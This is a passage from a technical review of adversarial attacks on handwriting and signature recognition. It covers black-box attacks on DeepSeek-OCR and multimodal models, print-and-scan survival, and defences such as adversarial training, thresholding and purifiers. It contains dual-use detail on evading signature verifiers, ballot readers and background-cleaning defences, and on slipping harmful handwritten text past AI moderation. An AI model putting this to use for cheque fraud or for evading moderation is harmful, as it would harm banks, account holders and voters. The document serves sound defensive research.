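People increasingly use multimodal models, which accept both images and text, to transcribe, summarise or answer questions about documents. There seem to be no published tests of these models on handwriting altered by small, deliberately computed changes. The nearest results concern other kinds of document or other kinds of attack.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that turns page images into text, using nothing but the text it returned. They score an output $a$ against the original transcription $b$ by

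$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{2M}{|a|+|b|},$$

where $M$ is the number of characters in matching blocks and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the texts. The attack estimates a gradient from random patterns, as in the query attacks on signatures, but tries each pattern both added to the image and subtracted from it. Unlike the TrOCR experiments, this one rounds every image to whole grey levels and saves it as a JPEG before the model reads it.

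In the pilot, the attack didn't reduce $\rho$ to 0.05 on any of the nine completed pages, and it failed to insert chosen text. On some demonstration pages the model failed badly, by repeating text, cutting it short or outputting its prompt. The 0.05 threshold is very strict, since almost none of the original text can survive. Changing "not" to "now" in the robot sentence would leave $\rho$ at 0.97, so the most harmful kind of error would count as a failed attack.

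The number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image, as Sun and colleagues stress, but the quality of the gradient estimate does. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, so by the earlier formula even 1,000 random patterns would give an estimate with a cosine of only about 0.02 with the true gradient. The score also changes in jumps, and a pattern contributes nothing if the model returns the same text for both versions of the image. The weak pilot results are therefore much stronger evidence that attacking with so little feedback is hard than that the model is robust. DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public, so a real attacker could use its gradients.

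*Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) tested 28 multimodal models on images designed to slip harmful text past content moderation, including text in a handwritten style. Qwen3-VL-235B read this text notably worse than standard text. The attacker in these tests chooses a style that is hard to read rather than making an invisible change to ordinary writing. *ArmorOCR* (2026) likewise found that most models scored close to zero on some kinds of disguised text. Work on documents in general, such as *Counterfeit Answers* (2025), attacks models that answer questions directly from a page image.

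A stronger language model could help or hurt the attacker. A model trained on text that includes Asimov's first law may output "not" whatever the pixels show, so the robot sentence might be harder to corrupt than it was with TrOCR. The same tendency could make a model wrongly "correct" an unusual but genuine sentence. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests whether models copy or correct errors in 1,455 printed English, Chinese and Korean documents with about 5% of their characters deliberately changed. Running the same test on handwritten lines, before and after an attack, would show whether the attack had changed what the model read from the image or only made it rely more on learned language patterns.

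## When a change to handwriting is small, and whether it survives on paper

Papers on adversarial handwriting usually measure the size of a change, and many say that people can't see it. But a signature image is mostly blank paper, so a change can be visible even when its measured size is tiny. Nearly all these measurements are also made on digital images, while a change on a real cheque has to survive printing and scanning.

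### Why noise shows on blank paper

In a photo of grass, neighbouring pixels differ by tens of grey levels, so an extra difference of five is hard to see. It is easier to see on blank paper, where neighbouring pixels are otherwise equal.

*AuthSig* compared ways of hiding a digital watermark in scanned signatures. It reports that strokes fill only about 14% of a signature image, so methods designed for photos had to put much of the watermark in the background. One tinted the paper, and another left green edges around the strokes.

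The structural similarity index (SSIM) partly captures this effect. It compares two images window by window:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two images. The constants are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. Suppose an attack adds grain with an RMSE of 5.5 that leaves the average brightness unchanged. On a patch of grass whose pixels have a standard deviation of 40, the SSIM is 0.99. On blank paper it is $58.5/(30.25+58.5) \approx 0.66$.

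SSIM also depends on whether the software stores blank paper as white or black. Darkening white paper evenly by 5.5 levels, from 255 to 249.5, gives an SSIM of 0.9998. Many signature systems invert the image first. The same change then takes the paper from 0 to 5.5, and the SSIM is 0.18. An SSIM for a signature therefore means little unless readers know whether it was calculated on the inverted image.

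### What an average can hide

The one-step attack by Hafemann and colleagues had an $L_2$ norm of 1,000 before clipping, equivalent to an RMSE of about 5.5. Very different changes can have about the same norm.

| Change | $L_2$ | RMSE | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 5.5 levels | 1,000 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Only the strokes (14% of pixels), by 14.7 levels | 1,000 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| A grey line of 50 by 2 pixels, 100 levels dark | 1,000 | 5.5 | 100 |
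| A solid black dot of 4 by 4 pixels | 1,020 | 5.6 | 255 |

The $L_\infty$ norm separates these cases but does not depend on how many pixels changed, so it would be the same for the black dot and for a page covered in black specks.

Average SSIM is a poor measure of the dot. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels, the dot falls inside only 196 of roughly 33,000. Even if SSIM were 0 in all 196, the average would still be 0.994, because the untouched blank windows all score 1. Adding blank paper also makes the measured change smaller. On a canvas twice as wide and twice as high, the dot's RMSE drops from 5.6 to 2.8, although the dot itself hasn't changed.

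Separate RMSEs for the strokes and the background would be more informative than a single RMSE for the whole image, as would the largest change within any small window.

### The comparison with ImageNet

Hafemann and colleagues claim that signatures need changes about three orders of magnitude larger than photos do. They reached this by comparing their own RMSE values, on a scale of 0 to 255, with a figure of 0.004 for ImageNet. But that figure comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which measured every distance on a scale of 0 to 1.

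The figure 0.004 does appear there, but as the average $L_\infty$ change in untargeted attacks. Hafemann and colleagues may instead have calculated an RMSE from the $L_2$ results. The average $L_2$ change needed to reach the least likely label was 2.22, and each photo has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so the RMSE is $2.22/\sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 0.0043$. Both figures are on a scale of 0 to 1, so the comparison is wrong by a factor of 255 either way.

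The next table compares the results on the same scales. The signature figures are for the Carlini-Wagner attack on SigNet features with a linear SVM.

| Attack | $L_2$, pixels from 0 to 1 | RMSE, pixels from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo, any wrong label | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Photo, random target label | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Photo, least likely label | 2.22 | 1.1 |
| Genuine signature rejected | 0.96 | 1.35 |
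| Skilled forgery accepted | 2.27 | 3.2 |
| Random forgery accepted | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| MNIST digit, random target label | 1.76 | 16 |

Getting a forged signature accepted takes about 7 to 13 times as much change per pixel as making a classifier give a photo a randomly chosen label, and about 3 to 6 times as much as making it give the photo the label it considers least likely.

Even this gap is partly due to image size. A photo has eight times as many values as a signature, so an attack can spread the same total change more thinly. Measured by $L_2$ norm, the change needed to get a skilled forgery accepted is almost exactly as large as the change needed to give a photo its least likely label. MNIST digits, with only 784 pixels, need a far larger RMSE than signatures do. Hafemann and colleagues are probably still right that the changes are easier to see on signatures than on photos, but this is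 due more to the blank paper than to the size of the changes.

### A change of one billionth of a grey level

The decision-based attack's average RMSE of $10^{-9}$ against CLBP features with an RBF SVM is so small because of how local binary patterns treat equal pixels. *Automatic Discrimination of Color Retinal Images using the Bag of Words Approach* (2016) gives the usual definition, in which each neighbour counts as 1 if it is at least as bright as the centre pixel and as 0 if it is darker. On blank paper all the pixels are equal, so the pattern is eight 1s. If the centre gets brighter by a billionth of a level, all eight neighbours are darker than it and the pattern becomes eight 0s, just as it would after a rise of 50 levels.

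With random noise, a pixel is the darkest in its block of nine only about one time in nine. Noise of any strength therefore changes most of the patterns on blank paper, which supplies most of the patterns in the image. If the decision-based attack starts from random noise, the noise on the blank paper fades as the image approaches the genuine signature, but the brighter pixels stay brighter than their neighbours, so the patterns stay wrong. CLBP also records the size of the differences, which does return to normal, but the wrong patterns were apparently enough for the attack to succeed. If so, the search merely stopped at $10^{-9}$, and more rounds would have reached a smaller value.

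The background results fit this explanation. When Hafemann and colleagues reset faint background pixels to 0, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, even though any changes within the strokes remained.

Rounding to whole grey levels would also undo the attack, because even if the whole change fell on a single pixel, it would move that pixel by less than a millionth of a level. Hafemann and colleagues measured the 100% success rate on unrounded images, so it is not evidence that the attack works on image files.

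But the underlying weakness remains after rounding. In one example with CLBP and a linear SVM, simulated annealing and rounding moved a genuine signature's score from 1.60 above the threshold to 0.27 below it, with an RMSE of only 0.21. Because rounded pixels change by whole grey levels, an RMSE that small means that at most about 1,450 of the 33,000 pixels changed. *Two decades of local binary patterns* (2016) describes LBP variants that ignore differences below a set size, which should help on nearly uniform areas.

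Rounding is a smaller problem for the Carlini-Wagner attack. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, correcting the rounded images pixel by pixel always restored the attack.

### When the attacker can only add ink

A printer can only add ink to a cheque, so it can't lighten an existing pen stroke. In early trials, Hafemann and colleagues found that a change limited to added ink needed an RMSE about 50% higher than one that could also lighten the image. They don't say which attack they used or how many signatures they tested. If the figure applies to the Carlini-Wagner attack, the average RMSE would rise from 1.35 to about 2 to get a genuine signature rejected, and from 6.1 to about 9 to get a random forgery accepted.

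The 50% also gives a clue about which pixels matter. Blank paper can't get any lighter, so the only changes that the limit rules out are those that lighten the strokes. If the score is roughly linear, the smallest change that moves it by $\Delta s$ has the size

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \frac{\Delta s}{\lVert g\rVert_2},$$

where $g$ is the part of the gradient that the attacker can use. Needing 1.5 times the change means that the usable part has only $1/1.5^2 \approx 44\%$ of the squared gradient. The other 56% would come from lightening strokes, which cover perhaps a seventh of the image. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that Li and colleagues gave up little when they restricted their attack to the ink.

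Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, used nearly the opposite limit. They let each pixel change by at most a fraction of its ink value, $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon x_i$, so blank pixels stay blank. On MNIST digits, their preferred version mostly makes parts of the strokes paler, which they compare to a blotchy pen or uneven pressure.

This limit affects which mistakes are easy to cause. "4" was the easiest wrong label for 23% of the nines when the attack could both add and remove ink, but for 63% when it could only remove ink, since a nine with a faded top looks like an open four. Someone printing over a written digit can only add ink, so turning a three into an eight suits them better. Beerens and Higham leave signatures and cheques to future work.

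An attacker could avoid the limit by printing the whole signature, including the pale patches, on an unsigned cheque. An app that receives only a photo might not detect this, but someone holding the cheque might notice that the signature was printed.

### Printing and scanning

A laser printer prints only black dots and imitates grey by spacing them out, which is called dithering. At 1,200 dots per inch, each pixel of a 200-pixel-per-inch scan covers 36 printer dots, and each dot darkens the pixel by about 7 grey levels. A change of 3 levels therefore either disappears or comes out more than twice as large as the attacker intended.

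Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) used those settings in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, the closest experiment to a printed attack on handwriting. They attacked models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In their scenario, a dishonest or hacked ballot printer alters ballots so that empty-looking bubbles count as votes. For three of the six models, the table shows the percentage of 500 empty bubbles that each model read as filled, in the digital images and after printing and scanning.

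| Largest change to a pixel | Linear SVM | Small convolutional network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 / 15.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 8 levels | 100 / 77.4 | 55 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 16 levels | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 64 levels | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 18.8 |

Printing completely stopped the 16-level attack on both convolutional networks but gave the SVM no protection. A model's resistance to the digital attack was a poor predictor of its resistance on paper. The attack accounted for neither the printer nor the separate network that removed printer noise from the scans, so an attacker who planned for both would probably do better.

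Dithering should be less of an obstacle with signatures. The verifier shrinks the image to 220 pixels across, so if the image covers 7 cm of paper, each pixel contains about 225 printer dots, and each dot changes the pixel's gray value by only about one level.

Positioning the pattern is a bigger problem. All the bubbles on a ballot look the same, so a printer can reuse one altered bubble, but every signature needs its own pattern, printed in exactly the right place. On a signature 7 cm wide, an error of a third of a millimetre shifts the pattern by one pixel, and turning the page by one degree in the scanner moves the ends of the signature by about two. The attacker can design a change that works despite small shifts and rotations, but Hafemann and colleagues note that this often takes more noise. Thresholding also erases any mark on blank paper that is fainter than the cut-off, so a background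 pattern has to be nearly as dark as faint ink to have any effect.

Changes to stroke shape survive much better. *AuthSig* hides 48 bits in features such as stroke weight and the curve of a turn. It recovered 97 to 99% of the bits from 205 signatures printed on two printers and captured with a scanner and three phones. This is only indirect evidence about attacks, because *AuthSig* trained the software that reads the bits to cope with distortion, while an attacker has to fool a verifier that somebody else trained. But it shows that small changes to a signature can survive on paper, and an attack that changes stroke shape seems more promising than one that adds faint grain.

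Nobody seems to have published a test that involved printing handwriting with an adversarial change, scanning it and giving it to a verifier or recogniser. Bird's robots wrote on paper, but they produced whole forgeries. For printed text, *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* reports that some of its examples also work on paper. It leaves open whether a change can survive an ordinary scanner and produce a chosen wrong word without visibly altering the original word.

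### Whether people notice

Researchers often rely on their own judgment when they call a change "imperceptible". Mahmood and colleagues judged changes of up to 8 levels unnoticeable on screen and 16 levels unnoticeable on paper. But in tests for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people correctly identified altered images most of the time at 4 levels and over 80% of the time at 8. Those images weren't ballots, but a change should be easier to see on screen against blank paper, so the 8-level limit is probably too high. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) also disputes the usual claim that attacks are imperceptible, because they leave visible traces when they have to fool a robust network reliably.

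Two studies tested people on handwritten digits. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people looked at original and altered MNIST digits and could still recognise the great majority of the altered ones, though they may still have noticed the changes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) asked 200 people to guess which wrong label a machine had given to each of 100 altered digits, and 89% of them did better than chance, so they must have seen some of the change.

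There seem to be no such studies of signatures. A fraudster cares whether a clerk would refuse the cheque, and a clerk could easily see a few specks and blame the scanner. A realistic test would show clerks one cheque at a time, mixed in with ordinary dirty scans and without the unaltered signature beside it, since comparing the two would make the changes much easier to spot than they are at work.

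## Which defences have been tested and what they achieve

Adversarial training is the best-tested defence for signatures. In 2019 tests, it more than doubled the change needed to get a genuine signature rejected, but an attacker with full access to the verifier still succeeded every time. The defence can still help a bank if it forces attackers to make changes that a clerk would notice.

### Training on attacked images

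Adversarial training, which also helped with handwritten Chinese characters, adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to keep the loss $J(X,y,\theta)$ low even after the worst change within a size limit $\epsilon$, measured here by the $L_2$ norm. For example, take a linear score $\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}X+b$ that should be positive. The worst change of length $\epsilon$ lowers this score by $\epsilon\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2$. If an image scores 2 and $\epsilon$ is 2, the score falls to 1 when the weights have length 0.5, which is still correct, but to −1 when they have length 1.5. Training therefore tends to produce weights that separate the classes without making the score too sensitive to small changes.

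The ensemble variant uses cheaper attacks, taken from several networks. Its loss is

$$\tilde J = \alpha J(X,y,\theta) + (1-\alpha)J(\tilde X,y,\theta),$$

where $\tilde X$ is a one-step adversarial example and $\alpha$ sets the balance between ordinary and attacked images. The one-step attack uses the gradient of either the network in training or another network that finished training earlier. If all the attacks came from the network itself, it could learn to give misleading gradients instead of becoming robust.

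Hafemann and colleagues applied standard and ensemble adversarial training to the network that produces SigNet features. They trained each person's SVM as usual, so a bank could enrol new customers as before. The budget $\epsilon$ was 2 for standard adversarial training and 5 for the ensemble variant. These values probably assume pixels from 0 to 1, because an $L_2$ norm of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale would be an RMSE of only 0.01. If so, they correspond to RMSEs of 2.8 and 7.0 on the 0-to-255 scale.

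Larger budgets made the network worse at its classification task, so the team chose these values as a compromise. The paper gives no equal error rates for verifiers that use the adversarially trained networks, so the effect on ordinary customers is unknown.

### Larger changes, but nearly the same success rate

The table shows results for the linear SVM when the attacker knows everything, including the retrained weights. The first two columns of figures give success rates for the one-step attack, and the last three give the average RMSE that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed.

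| Network | One step, genuine rejected (%) | One step, skilled forgery accepted (%) | RMSE, genuine rejected | RMSE, skilled forgery accepted | RMSE, random forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 | 40.8 | 1.31 | 2.99 | 5.98 |
| Ensemble variant | 91.4 | 29.3 | 1.35 | 4.71 | 8.61 |
| Adversarial training | 91.4 | 48.9 | 3.19 | 6.18 | 10.81 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded in 93 to 100% of cases on all three networks. It has no limit on the size of the change it makes to an image, so a defence can only force it to make larger changes. After adversarial training, the changes that caused false rejections averaged slightly above 2.8, which was probably the limit used in training. The training therefore seems to have worked about as designed, and the attack succeeded by exceeding that limit.

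For random forgeries, the required change of 10.8 is about as large as the change in the altered forgery where Hafemann and colleagues could see the noise. A person checking accepted cheques would be more likely to catch such an image, but the visible noise would not help a fully automatic system.

Adversarial training also increased the number of skilled forgeries that the one-step attack got accepted, from 71 to 85 of 174. With the RBF kernel, the number rose from 60 to 80, but on MCYT-75 alone it didn't change with either kernel.

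A plausible reason is that training made the gradient a more reliable indicator of which direction to step in. On the undefended network, the successful single steps had an average RMSE of 4.2, more than the 3.0 that Carlini-Wagner needed on average, yet the attack failed on most forgeries, so many steps must have gone in a poor direction. On the adversarially trained network, the steps averaged 4.9, less than the 6.2 that Carlini-Wagner needed, and almost half of the attacks succeeded.

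The results are better for a bank that keeps its network secret. Adversarial training cut false rejections caused by one-step attacks from 60% to 23%, and the ensemble variant cut them to 45%. But with adversarial training, the number of skilled forgeries accepted under one-step attacks rose from 4 to 14 out of 174. The attacker's surrogate had only ordinary training. An attacker who suspected adversarial training could train the surrogate the same way, and more attacks might then transfer to the bank's network.

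### Removing the background

Otsu's algorithm, which these verifiers already use to clean their images, tries every possible cut-off and picks the one that best separates the pixels into two groups. For a cut-off $t$, it calculates

$$\sigma_B^2(t) = w_0 w_1(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the cut-off and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average values. The best cut-off gives the largest result, and pixels below it become 0.

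The 2019 attacks altered the images after this cleaning, so Hafemann and colleagues cleaned the attacked images again. If someone edited a cheque photo before sending it to the bank, the cleaning would also come after the edit. The second cleaning should barely reduce accuracy on unaltered signatures, because the verifier was trained on cleaned ones.

On the undefended network, cleaning reduced the success rates of both gradient-free attacks to below 2%, but the one-step attack still made the network reject 88.5% of genuine signatures. The next table gives Carlini-Wagner's success rates after cleaning, again for the linear SVM.

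| Network | Genuine rejected (%) | Skilled forgery accepted (%) | Random forgery accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 18.4 | 12.1 | 0 |
| Ensemble variant | 2.9 | 21.8 | 7.5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.0 | 77.0 | 45.4 |

Cleaning looks far less effective on the adversarially trained network, partly because fooling that network takes larger changes, which can exceed the cleaning threshold. For example, if the threshold is 60 and an attack on the undefended network raises some blank pixels from 0 to 30, cleaning resets them to 0. If the trained network requires 2.4 times the change, the same pixels reach 72 and stay in the image.

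The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, though. The changes that got random forgeries accepted by the undefended network had an RMSE of 6.0, and none of these attacks still worked after cleaning. On the trained network, smaller changes to genuine signatures, with an RMSE of 3.2, still worked after cleaning in 77% of cases. The location of the change probably matters too, since strokes are already above the cut-off.

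The one-step attack takes a step of fixed size before clipping. In successful attacks on genuine signatures, the RMSE after clipping was about 4.2 on the undefended network and 4.8 on the trained one. The trained network's gradient therefore seems to put less of the step into lightening blank paper, which clipping undoes. If more of the change goes into the strokes, it may also be harder to see than its larger RMSE suggests.

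Carlini-Wagner stops at a small change when that is enough to fool the verifier, and on the undefended network little of that change survived cleaning. The one-step attack made a larger change to the same kind of image and usually survived. A Carlini-Wagner attacker could also have made a larger change, so the 18.4% is a poor measure of how safe the undefended network is and is not a reason for a bank to avoid using both defences. Comparing both networks after cleaning, with the same limit on the RMSE, would show whether the combination helps.

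### An attacker who knows about the defence

In the cleaning experiment, the team made attack images that fooled the verifier without cleaning, then checked whether they still fooled it after cleaning. An attacker who knew about the defence would account for it while searching for an attack image. The full-knowledge results for adversarial training do cover this kind of attacker, because the team computed those attacks on the retrained network itself.

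Hafemann and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get past background removal by adding only pixels above the cut-off. This makes the search harder, because each pixel must be either 0 or above the cut-off. The attacker can also limit changes to the strokes. The 2021 attack by Li and colleagues did this and got past background cleaning, so thresholding alone is a weak defence.

Two general methods help when a defence blocks or scrambles the gradient. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real cleaning step $g$ to get the verifier's answer but replaces it with something simpler when calculating the gradient. Often the replacement is to pretend that $g$ changes nothing:

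$$\nabla_X J(g(X)) \approx \nabla_Z J(Z)\big|_{Z=g(X)}.$$

For ink that stays above the cut-off, this approximation is nearly exact, because thresholding doesn't change those pixels.

The second method, expectation over transformation (EOT), deals with random defences. If the system rotates or resizes each image by a random amount, the attacker averages the gradient over many such transformations $t_i$:

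$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_X J(t_i(X)).$$

The resulting change works for most of the transformations, so the attacker doesn't need to predict which one the system will use.

In experiments on general images, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA still works against blurring and JPEG compression but much less well against cleaning with diffusion models. Diffusion models change even a clean image considerably, so assuming that they change nothing is a bad approximation. Attacks with better approximations may still succeed. *PurSAMERE* (2026) cites earlier work in which randomised cleaning methods lost much of their accuracy under strong attacks with EOT.

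A defence can also try to detect attacked images and refuse them. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which concerns general images, describes the informed attack on such a defence as a search for an image that both fools the classifier and evades the detector. It recommends attacking each detector directly.

Few defences for handwriting have been tested this way. It is unclear whether Guo and colleagues tested their adversarial training like this. The random transformations that Zhao and colleagues tried are an obvious target for EOT, and Ngo and colleagues did not train a generator to beat their retrained verifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* mentions a defence that transforms the time series of recorded pen movements.

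### Rebuilding the image with a network

A purifier rebuilds an image before the recogniser processes it, ideally keeping the character and removing the attack. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) builds one from autoencoders, trains it only on unaltered images and leaves the recogniser's weights unchanged. The paper tests it on MNIST digits and on EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters.

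Kumar and colleagues train an autoencoder with an extra loss term based on topology, the study of properties such as connections and loops that survive stretching. They argue that attacks disturb local pixels but not this overall structure. But their loss compares distances between the images in a training batch with distances between their compressed versions, so it preserves which images are near each other rather than shapes within an image, such as the loop in a handwritten "a".

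They tested informed attacks. The table gives the percentage F1 score, a combined measure of missed and wrong labels, first without the purifier and then with it.

| Attack | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| EOT | 3.4 / 90.7 | 1.4 / 73.3 |
| EOT and BPDA together | 3.2 / 64.7 | 1.4 / 58.9 |
| BPDA | 4.4 / 15.7 | 2.0 / 12.8 |

An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the bottom row is the fairest measure of the defence. Kumar and colleagues take the good results under EOT as a sign that topology reshapes the gradients. A simpler explanation is that averaging over transformations the purifier doesn't use weakened the attack. Because the purifier consists of neural networks, an attacker with its weights could probably calculate the gradient directly and might do better than BPDA.

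Accuracy on unaltered characters falls only slightly, and the recognisers still read about 98% of digits and 94% of letters correctly. The results against PGD and the one-step attack give little evidence of protection for digits, because those attacks changed each pixel by at most 2.6 grey levels and the undefended digit recogniser already had an F1 score of about 97%.

### Redrawing the strokes

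Hafemann and colleagues suggest that defences could use the fact that handwriting comes from the path of a pen. Huang, Heng and colleagues (2018), in *Stroke-based Character Reconstruction*, had already tried this on digits. One network describes the character as four curved strokes, and another draws those strokes on a clean background. Each stroke is a curve

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2P_0 + 2(1-t)t\,P_1 + t^2P_2, \qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

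where each point $P$ has two coordinates and a pen width. The whole character therefore becomes 36 numbers, which can't describe fine grain or scattered specks.

Across ten kinds of attack on MNIST, average accuracy was 13% without a defence, 62.7% with black-and-white thresholding and 88.6% with redrawn strokes. People read 88.9% of the same attacked images correctly, so some of the errors that remained after redrawing may be on digits that the attacks had made unreadable. Accuracy against Carlini-Wagner attacks that change only a few pixels was 0% with thresholding and 79 to 86% with redrawing.

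These attacks were not adapted to the defence, however. Both drawing networks have gradients, so an attacker who knows the defence could use them to search for a change that makes the first network misplace a stroke. The recogniser would then receive the misplaced stroke as a clean line. Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits, so it is unknown whether the defence lowers it.

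Many Chinese characters need more than four strokes. Signatures are a bigger problem, because redrawing could remove the small irregularities that distinguish a genuine one from a good forgery. The method is therefore more promising for reading the amounts on cheques than for verifying the signatures.

### Detecting or preventing copied handwriting

A generated forgery may contain no small adversarial change to remove, so a bank would need to recognise that a machine made it. General detectors of AI-generated images may not do this reliably. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) tested such detectors on 27,000 synthetic document images from 13 generation methods. They were substantially less accurate on these than on generated photos, even under the same generation conditions. Areas dense with text gave the best evidence, so a lone signature on blank paper is probably harder to detect as generated.

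Another approach is to make handwriting harder to copy before publishing it. *InkShield* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversarial change to the owner's image. The change stays within the ink near the edges of strokes and alters each pixel by at most 16 grey levels. It moves the image's style away from the owner's and towards that of a very different writer, and disrupts a frozen handwriting generator.

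The test covered 161 writers from the IAM database. When the generator worked from an unprotected handwriting sample, two networks that identify writers placed the imitated writer among their top five guesses for 36.5% of generated words. Protecting the sample reduced this to 8.8%, compared with 3.1% for random guessing. The generator's imitations were only moderately successful even without protection, since the same two networks placed the correct writer in the top five for 85 to 92% of real words.

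In the main experiments, the forger gives the protected image to the generator unaltered. An informed forger would first try to undo the protection, perhaps by smoothing or redrawing the strokes. The protection doesn't change the verifier, so it doesn't directly reduce the verifier's accuracy. But if a customer used a protected image as a reference signature, the altered style might cause false rejections.

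*AuthSig* hides 48 bits in each generated signature to stop people from reusing scanned signatures. The bits link the signature to details such as the document and an expiry date, so a copy pasted into another document would fail the check even though it looks genuine.

Software recovered over 98% of the bits after most digital distortions, and 93.7% when doubled brightness erased some light strokes. At 98% accuracy per bit, all 48 bits would be right only 38% of the time if errors are independent. A system that tolerated up to four wrong bits would accept 99.7% of valid signatures, and a random guess would pass less than once in a billion attempts.

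The tests of *AuthSig* cover accidental damage, but not an attacker who tries to forge the hidden bits. Removing the bits wouldn't help a forger, because the signature would then fail the check. But a neural network reads the bits, so someone with its weights could look for a small change to the signature that makes the network output the bits for another document. *AuthSig* also can't protect an ordinary pen signature on a cheque, because only signatures drawn by its generator contain the hidden bits.

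## How attacks on recorded pen movement differ from attacks on images

An online system receives the path of the pen, so adding noise to its input moves the strokes instead of greying the paper around them. The altered writing often looks shaky. A 2026 attack on online recognisers avoids most of the shakiness by inserting and deleting recorded points, and it also works much better on networks the attacker has never seen.

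Researchers have studied attacks on online systems much less than attacks on offline ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Yataro Tamura, Brian Kenji Iwana and Jiseok Lee, 2026) cites six earlier papers on attacking offline handwriting and only two on attacking online handwriting.

### What an online system receives

A tablet records the pen's position many times a second, as at least two coordinates each time. Bird notes that signature devices can also record the pen's angle.

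A recording contains far fewer numbers than an image. The signature images used with SigNet features have 33,000 pixels, whereas a digit stored as 50 points has 100 coordinates. Having fewer inputs reduces the advantage of a deliberate change over random noise, which the earlier linear estimate puts at about 10-fold for the digit and 180-fold for the image. All else being equal, an attacker therefore has to change each coordinate more, relative to its range, than each pixel.

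### Why noise on coordinates looks like jitter

An attack can change every pixel of an image by 5 grey levels and leave each stroke where it was. A recorded pen path has no brightness to change, and adding 0.1 mm to a coordinate moves the ink by 0.1 mm. A gradient attack picks the direction for each coordinate separately, so neighbouring points often move in opposite directions and a smooth curve becomes a zigzag.

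Speed and acceleration make the problem worse. With a time $\Delta t$ between points, the acceleration at point $t$ is approximately

$$a_t = \frac{x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

A shift in pen position that is barely visible on the page could be easy for software to detect by checking acceleration. If a tablet records 100 points a second and an attack shifts them alternately 0.1 mm up and 0.1 mm down, the acceleration changes by $4 \times 0.1/0.01^2 = 4{,}000$ mm/s². A pen that swings 2 mm to either side five times a second reaches only about 2,000 mm/s².

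The shifts in the 2026 experiments were larger than this. Tamura and colleagues scaled the coordinates to between −1 and 1. On Unipen, a collection of recorded digits and letters, they let most of the standard attacks move each coordinate by up to 0.1, which is 5% of the character's width or height. If a digit's path is 4 units long, its 50 points are about 0.08 apart, so an attack can move a point further sideways than the distance to its neighbour.

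Smoothing doesn't automatically solve this. One attack averages the gradient over neighbouring time steps, but its digits had the lowest SSIM of all the attacks tested when drawn as images. This is probably because smoothing pushes neighbouring points in the same direction, which shifts whole sections of a stroke.

### Inserting and deleting points

The new attack changes which points are in the sequence but leaves most coordinates unchanged. It chooses these points using Grad-CAM, a method for estimating which parts of an input contributed most to a network's output.

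A convolutional network for pen paths has filters that respond at different times. Let $A^k_\tau$ be the response of filter $k$ at time $\tau$, and let $z_y$ be the network's raw score for the correct character. Grad-CAM first calculates how much each filter matters, averaged over the $T'$ time steps in that layer, and then adds up the weighted responses:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{\tau}\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial A^k_\tau}, \qquad s_\tau = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_\tau.$$

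If two filters have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and respond with 2 and 1 at some moment, the salience there is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$. The layer may have fewer time steps than the recording, so the attack interpolates to get a salience for every recorded point. Each round then works as follows:

1. Find the two neighbouring points with the lowest average salience and insert a new point halfway between them.
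2. Delete the point with the highest salience, leaving the two endpoints and the newly inserted point alone.
3. Stop if the network now gives the wrong label. Otherwise start another round, up to a fixed maximum.

Suppose a capital L is recorded as the points (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), with saliences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The first two points have the lowest average salience of any adjacent pair, so the attack inserts (0, 1.5) between them. The corner at (0, 0) has the highest salience, so the attack deletes it. The new sequence is (0, 2), (0, 1.5), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0).

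The letter still has five points, but its shape has changed. A diagonal line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) now cuts off the corner, passing about 0.71 units from it on a letter 2 units high. If the attack had deleted (1, 0) instead, the drawing would not have changed, because that point lies on a straight line between its neighbours.

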